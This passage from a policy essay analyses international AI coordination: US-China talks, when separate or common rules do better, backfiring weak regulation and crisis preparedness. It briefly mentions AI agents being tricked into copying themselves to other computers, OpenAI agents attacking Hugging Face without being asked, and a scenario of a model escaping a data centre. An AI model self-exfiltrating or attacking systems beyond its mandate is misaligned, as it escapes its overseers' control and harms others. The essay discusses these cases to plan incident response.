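Bessent also announced that the leaders had agreed never to let AI launch a major military operation without a human involved. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White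 House put the agreement in writing.

The incident channel is just as vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If it works, it could affect deployment. For example, if an American developer discovered that its agents could be tricked into copying themselves to other computers, a prompt warning would let Chinese companies check their own agents and switch off any with the same fault.

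The talks also depend on the trade relationship. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, also lead the AI dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips and on the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A shared forum could let the two countries exchange concessions on chips for concessions on safety, but a tariff dispute could also end the AI talks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

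None of this has yet required either country to hold back a system. In the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Abiri called for the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would directly affect deployment, but Trump made it less likely when he said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

### When separate rules do better

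Countries are sometimes better off with their own rules, and in those cases this record is no loss. In his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*, the economist Wallace Oates compared a uniform level of a public service with levels that each place chooses for itself. If the service has no effects outside the place that provides it, and providing it centrally saves no money, separate choices are at least as good as a uniform level, and better if people in different places want different levels. Spillovers favour a common rule, because each place ignores its effects on the others.

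Suppose country A values each unit of safety at 6 and country B values it at 2. As in the five-country model, restraint of r costs a country r²/2. Acting alone, A chooses restraint of 6 and B chooses 2. If neither country's restraint affects the other, the best single level for both is 4, which is too lax for A and too strict for B.

Now suppose a share t of the safety each country produces also reaches the other. With separate rules, their combined payoff is 20 + 24t. With a common rule, the best level is 4(1 + t) and the combined payoff is 16(1 + t)².

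| Share of safety that reaches the other country | Combined payoff, separate rules | Combined payoff, best common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 |
| 25% | 26 | 25 |
| 50% | 32 | 36 |
| 100% | 44 | 64 |

The common rule becomes better once about 31 percent of the safety spills over to the other country. If both countries valued safety equally, at 4, separate rules would never be better, and the common rule would be better with any spillover.

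Countries can also agree to different limits. When half of the safety spills over, limits of 7 for A and 5 for B would give a combined payoff of 37, slightly more than the best uniform rule. Oates's comparison is therefore a weaker argument against agreements in general than against agreements that set the same limit for every country.

### Hiring, intimate images and biological weapons

Countries have good reason to set their own rules for AI hiring tools. They disagree about which groups to protect, how much an employer may know about an applicant and whether fairness means equal treatment or equal results. Most of the harm also falls within the country where the tool is used, as with biased lending. Some people apply for jobs across borders, but probably too few to justify a single global rule.

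Separate rules on hiring also let governments learn from one another's mistakes. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit, partly because the law let employers decide whether it applied to them. Another city can now write a better law, but if every country had adopted New York's version at the same time, governments would have had no better version to compare it with.

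AI-generated intimate images fall between the two extremes. Most governments agree that nobody should make or share sexual images of a real person without consent, so a common ban would override few national preferences. The images also cross borders easily. But countries disagree about consensual pornography, satire and how quickly a website must remove a picture. They could reasonably agree on a minimum offence and have their police forces help each other, while each country sets its own rules on the rest.

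The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, requires members to make it a crime to share intimate images without consent. But it defines such an image as a "visual recording" of something private, which may not cover AI-generated images. Indonesia and Malaysia acted against Grok without needing a treaty.

The case for a common rule is strongest for models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Almost no government wants such weapons in private hands, so governments' preferences are similar, and most of the benefit of one country's restraint goes to other countries.

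A common rule on these models could still be narrow. It might require developers to test for biological dangers before release and to keep the weights private if a model fails. Each country could decide which agency did the testing. At first, only countries whose developers could build such models would have to join. More countries would have such developers as the technology became cheaper, so an agreement limited to today's leaders might not last.

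### What common rules cost

International coordination takes time. UN members called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in September 2024, and the dialogue first met in July 2026, 22 months later. By contrast, the US government, acting alone, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 three days after the model's release. Acting that quickly has its own dangers, as Anthropic's American customers discovered, but a process as slow as the UN's can't respond to a faulty model in time.

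Negotiators may also lower a standard until the least willing country accepts it. In the two-country example with half of the safety spilling over, the best common rule is 6. This rule raises A's payoff from 24 to 36 but lowers B's from 8 to 0. B will refuse unless A pays it at least 8, which A could afford. If payment is impossible, the countries may settle for a much weaker rule. Chatham House warns that UN decisions by consensus risk ending up at the lowest common denominator.

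Common rules also mean that countries try fewer approaches. When the EU, China and the United States regulate chatbots differently, their results can show which approach prevents harm, if they share them. A mistake in a single worldwide approach would also affect every country.

Coordination can also take the final decision away from governments that want to keep it. The American objection to "globalist regulation" is partly about this loss of sovereignty. Chatham House thinks China couldn't accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Smaller countries may have to apply rules that a few powerful countries wrote.

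A common rule is also harder to correct than a national one. The United States lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, while the EU needed about eight months to postpone parts of its AI Act. Amending a treaty can take much longer, because many parliaments have to approve the change.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains evidence for both coordinating and acting alone. Bengio and colleagues warn that users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models and that competition can weaken developers' incentives to manage risk. Both points favour common rules. But they also find little evidence on how well many safety measures work in practice, and they stress that AI capabilities change faster than evidence about them accumulates. A government that considered only these last two findings might prefer to try a temporary measure at home first.

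The two sets of findings apply to different decisions. Uncertainty about which test works best is a good reason not to fix one test in a treaty, but a much weaker reason to let each country publish a model's weights whenever it likes, because publication can't be undone either.

### Can a weak common standard be worse than none?

The effect of a common standard depends first on whether countries may exceed it. Suppose A and B have committed to a single rule that they must set by consensus, and B holds out for 3, the uniform level it likes best. If A has to come down from 6 to 3, total restraint is 6, compared with 8 under separate rules, and both countries are worse off. If 3 is only a minimum, A stays at 6 and B rises from 2 to 3, so the total is 9.

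Even a minimum safety standard can reduce safety if it leads someone else to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this in a supply chain. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a purpose such as medical advice. Each can make the product safer, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

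In the simplest version, the two companies choose only how much safety to add. Suppose each company earns 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and its cost is the square of the number of units it adds. The numbers are invented, but the equations come from Laufer and colleagues.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Safety of the product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
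|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must deliver at least 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Generalist must add at least 1.5 and specialist must deliver at least 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 2. A law that requires the specialist to deliver 1.8 lowers safety by a tenth, to that level. The generalist knows that the specialist will have to reach 1.8 even if the generalist adds nothing, so it stops paying for safety, and the specialist does just enough to comply.

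The law backfires only between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, it has no effect because the generalist would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. Above 2, the finished product has to be safer than it was without a law, but the specialist makes almost no profit.

Minimum safety standards for both companies avoid the problem and raise both companies' profits. Each unit of safety earns money for both, but a company acting alone considers only its own share and so provides too little. The standards commit both companies to the additional safety they would have liked to promise each other. In a fuller example with three specialists, in which the companies also choose how well the product performs, Laufer and colleagues find that regulating only the specialists makes two of the three products less safe. Adding a minimum standard for the generalist prevents this.

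The model assumes that customers pay more for safer products, that penalties are strict enough that no one breaks the law, and that the specialist can make up for safety the generalist left out. The last assumption is doubtful for biological weapons, because a company that builds a medical chatbot can't easily remove dangerous knowledge from the AI model underneath it.

The model also has one regulator and no countries, so nobody in it can move abroad, race a rival or refuse to sign a treaty. Its result therefore can't show that a weak treaty would make the world less safe. But it raises the possibility that if countries that import AI agreed on modest duties for the hospitals and banks that use it, foreign developers would leave the safety work to them. The EU's AI Act partly guards against this by also putting duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. A weak common standard is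 most likely to do harm when it replaces stricter national rules or applies only to the users of an AI model someone else built.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House expects substantive and lasting rules to emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become clearly worse for politicians than coordinating. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through treaties when it can regulate them at home, and that other countries care more about access to AI than about governing it. Regulators are also short of money and information. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while single companies spend many times that on data centres, and agencies often depend on what developers choose to tell them.

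Nuclear power offers some support for this view. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders. It took effect the following month, and few peacetime treaties have been adopted and brought into force so quickly.

The events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the theory that crises produce rules. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. By September there was a voluntary accord in Washington and an incident channel with Beijing, but neither limits releases. The attack may have been too small to count as a crisis, but if every incident that doesn't lead to rules is dismissed as too small, the theory can't be wrong, and governments can't learn much from it about what to expect. A crisis could also make agreement harder, for example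 if each country blamed the other's model.

Small coalitions can form before every country is alarmed about AI. In the earlier treaty model, a pact of two or three countries was stable even though full membership wasn't. Chatham House describes a shift towards alliances based on shared economic interests, such as the American-led Pax Silica on supply-chain security. It cites the AI policy scholar Anton Leicht, who thinks such groups may eventually become stronger than ones based on shared values. Members could attach safety conditions to the chips and investment they already exchange. So far, though, these groups exist mainly to help their members compete, and one built to stay ahead of China would be poorly suited to negotiating joint restraint with it.

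Preparing for emergencies requires even less agreement. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how organisations would respond together after one. He proposes that a public authority run a registry of response plans. Independent experts would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a developer's data centre. Developers, cloud companies, power operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps, such as a developer's plan that relies on a cloud company to cut off the model when the cloud company's plan doesn't mention doing so.

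Participants can file such plans without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. Mengesha considers this an advantage, because experiments on climate cooperation found that contributions collapse when people don't know where the dangerous threshold lies. Knowing what others will do could restore some of the confidence lost to this uncertainty.

But preparation has the same free-rider problem as prevention. Companies may prefer to keep their plans vague, and a promise to act in an emergency requires nothing of them until the emergency comes. Mengesha therefore proposes rewarding good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts, and making companies post bonds they would lose if they failed to act. He doesn't say how to impose such penalties on a foreign government.

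Chernobyl is evidence for the value of preparation as well as for the crisis theory. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting cross-border radiation in 1985, so negotiators in 1986 had a text to start from. The United States and China could prepare for AI in the same way now by agreeing what counts as a serious incident, who answers the channel at night and which systems each would suspend after a warning. They could do this without showing each other their models, and it would not delay any releases before the first alert.
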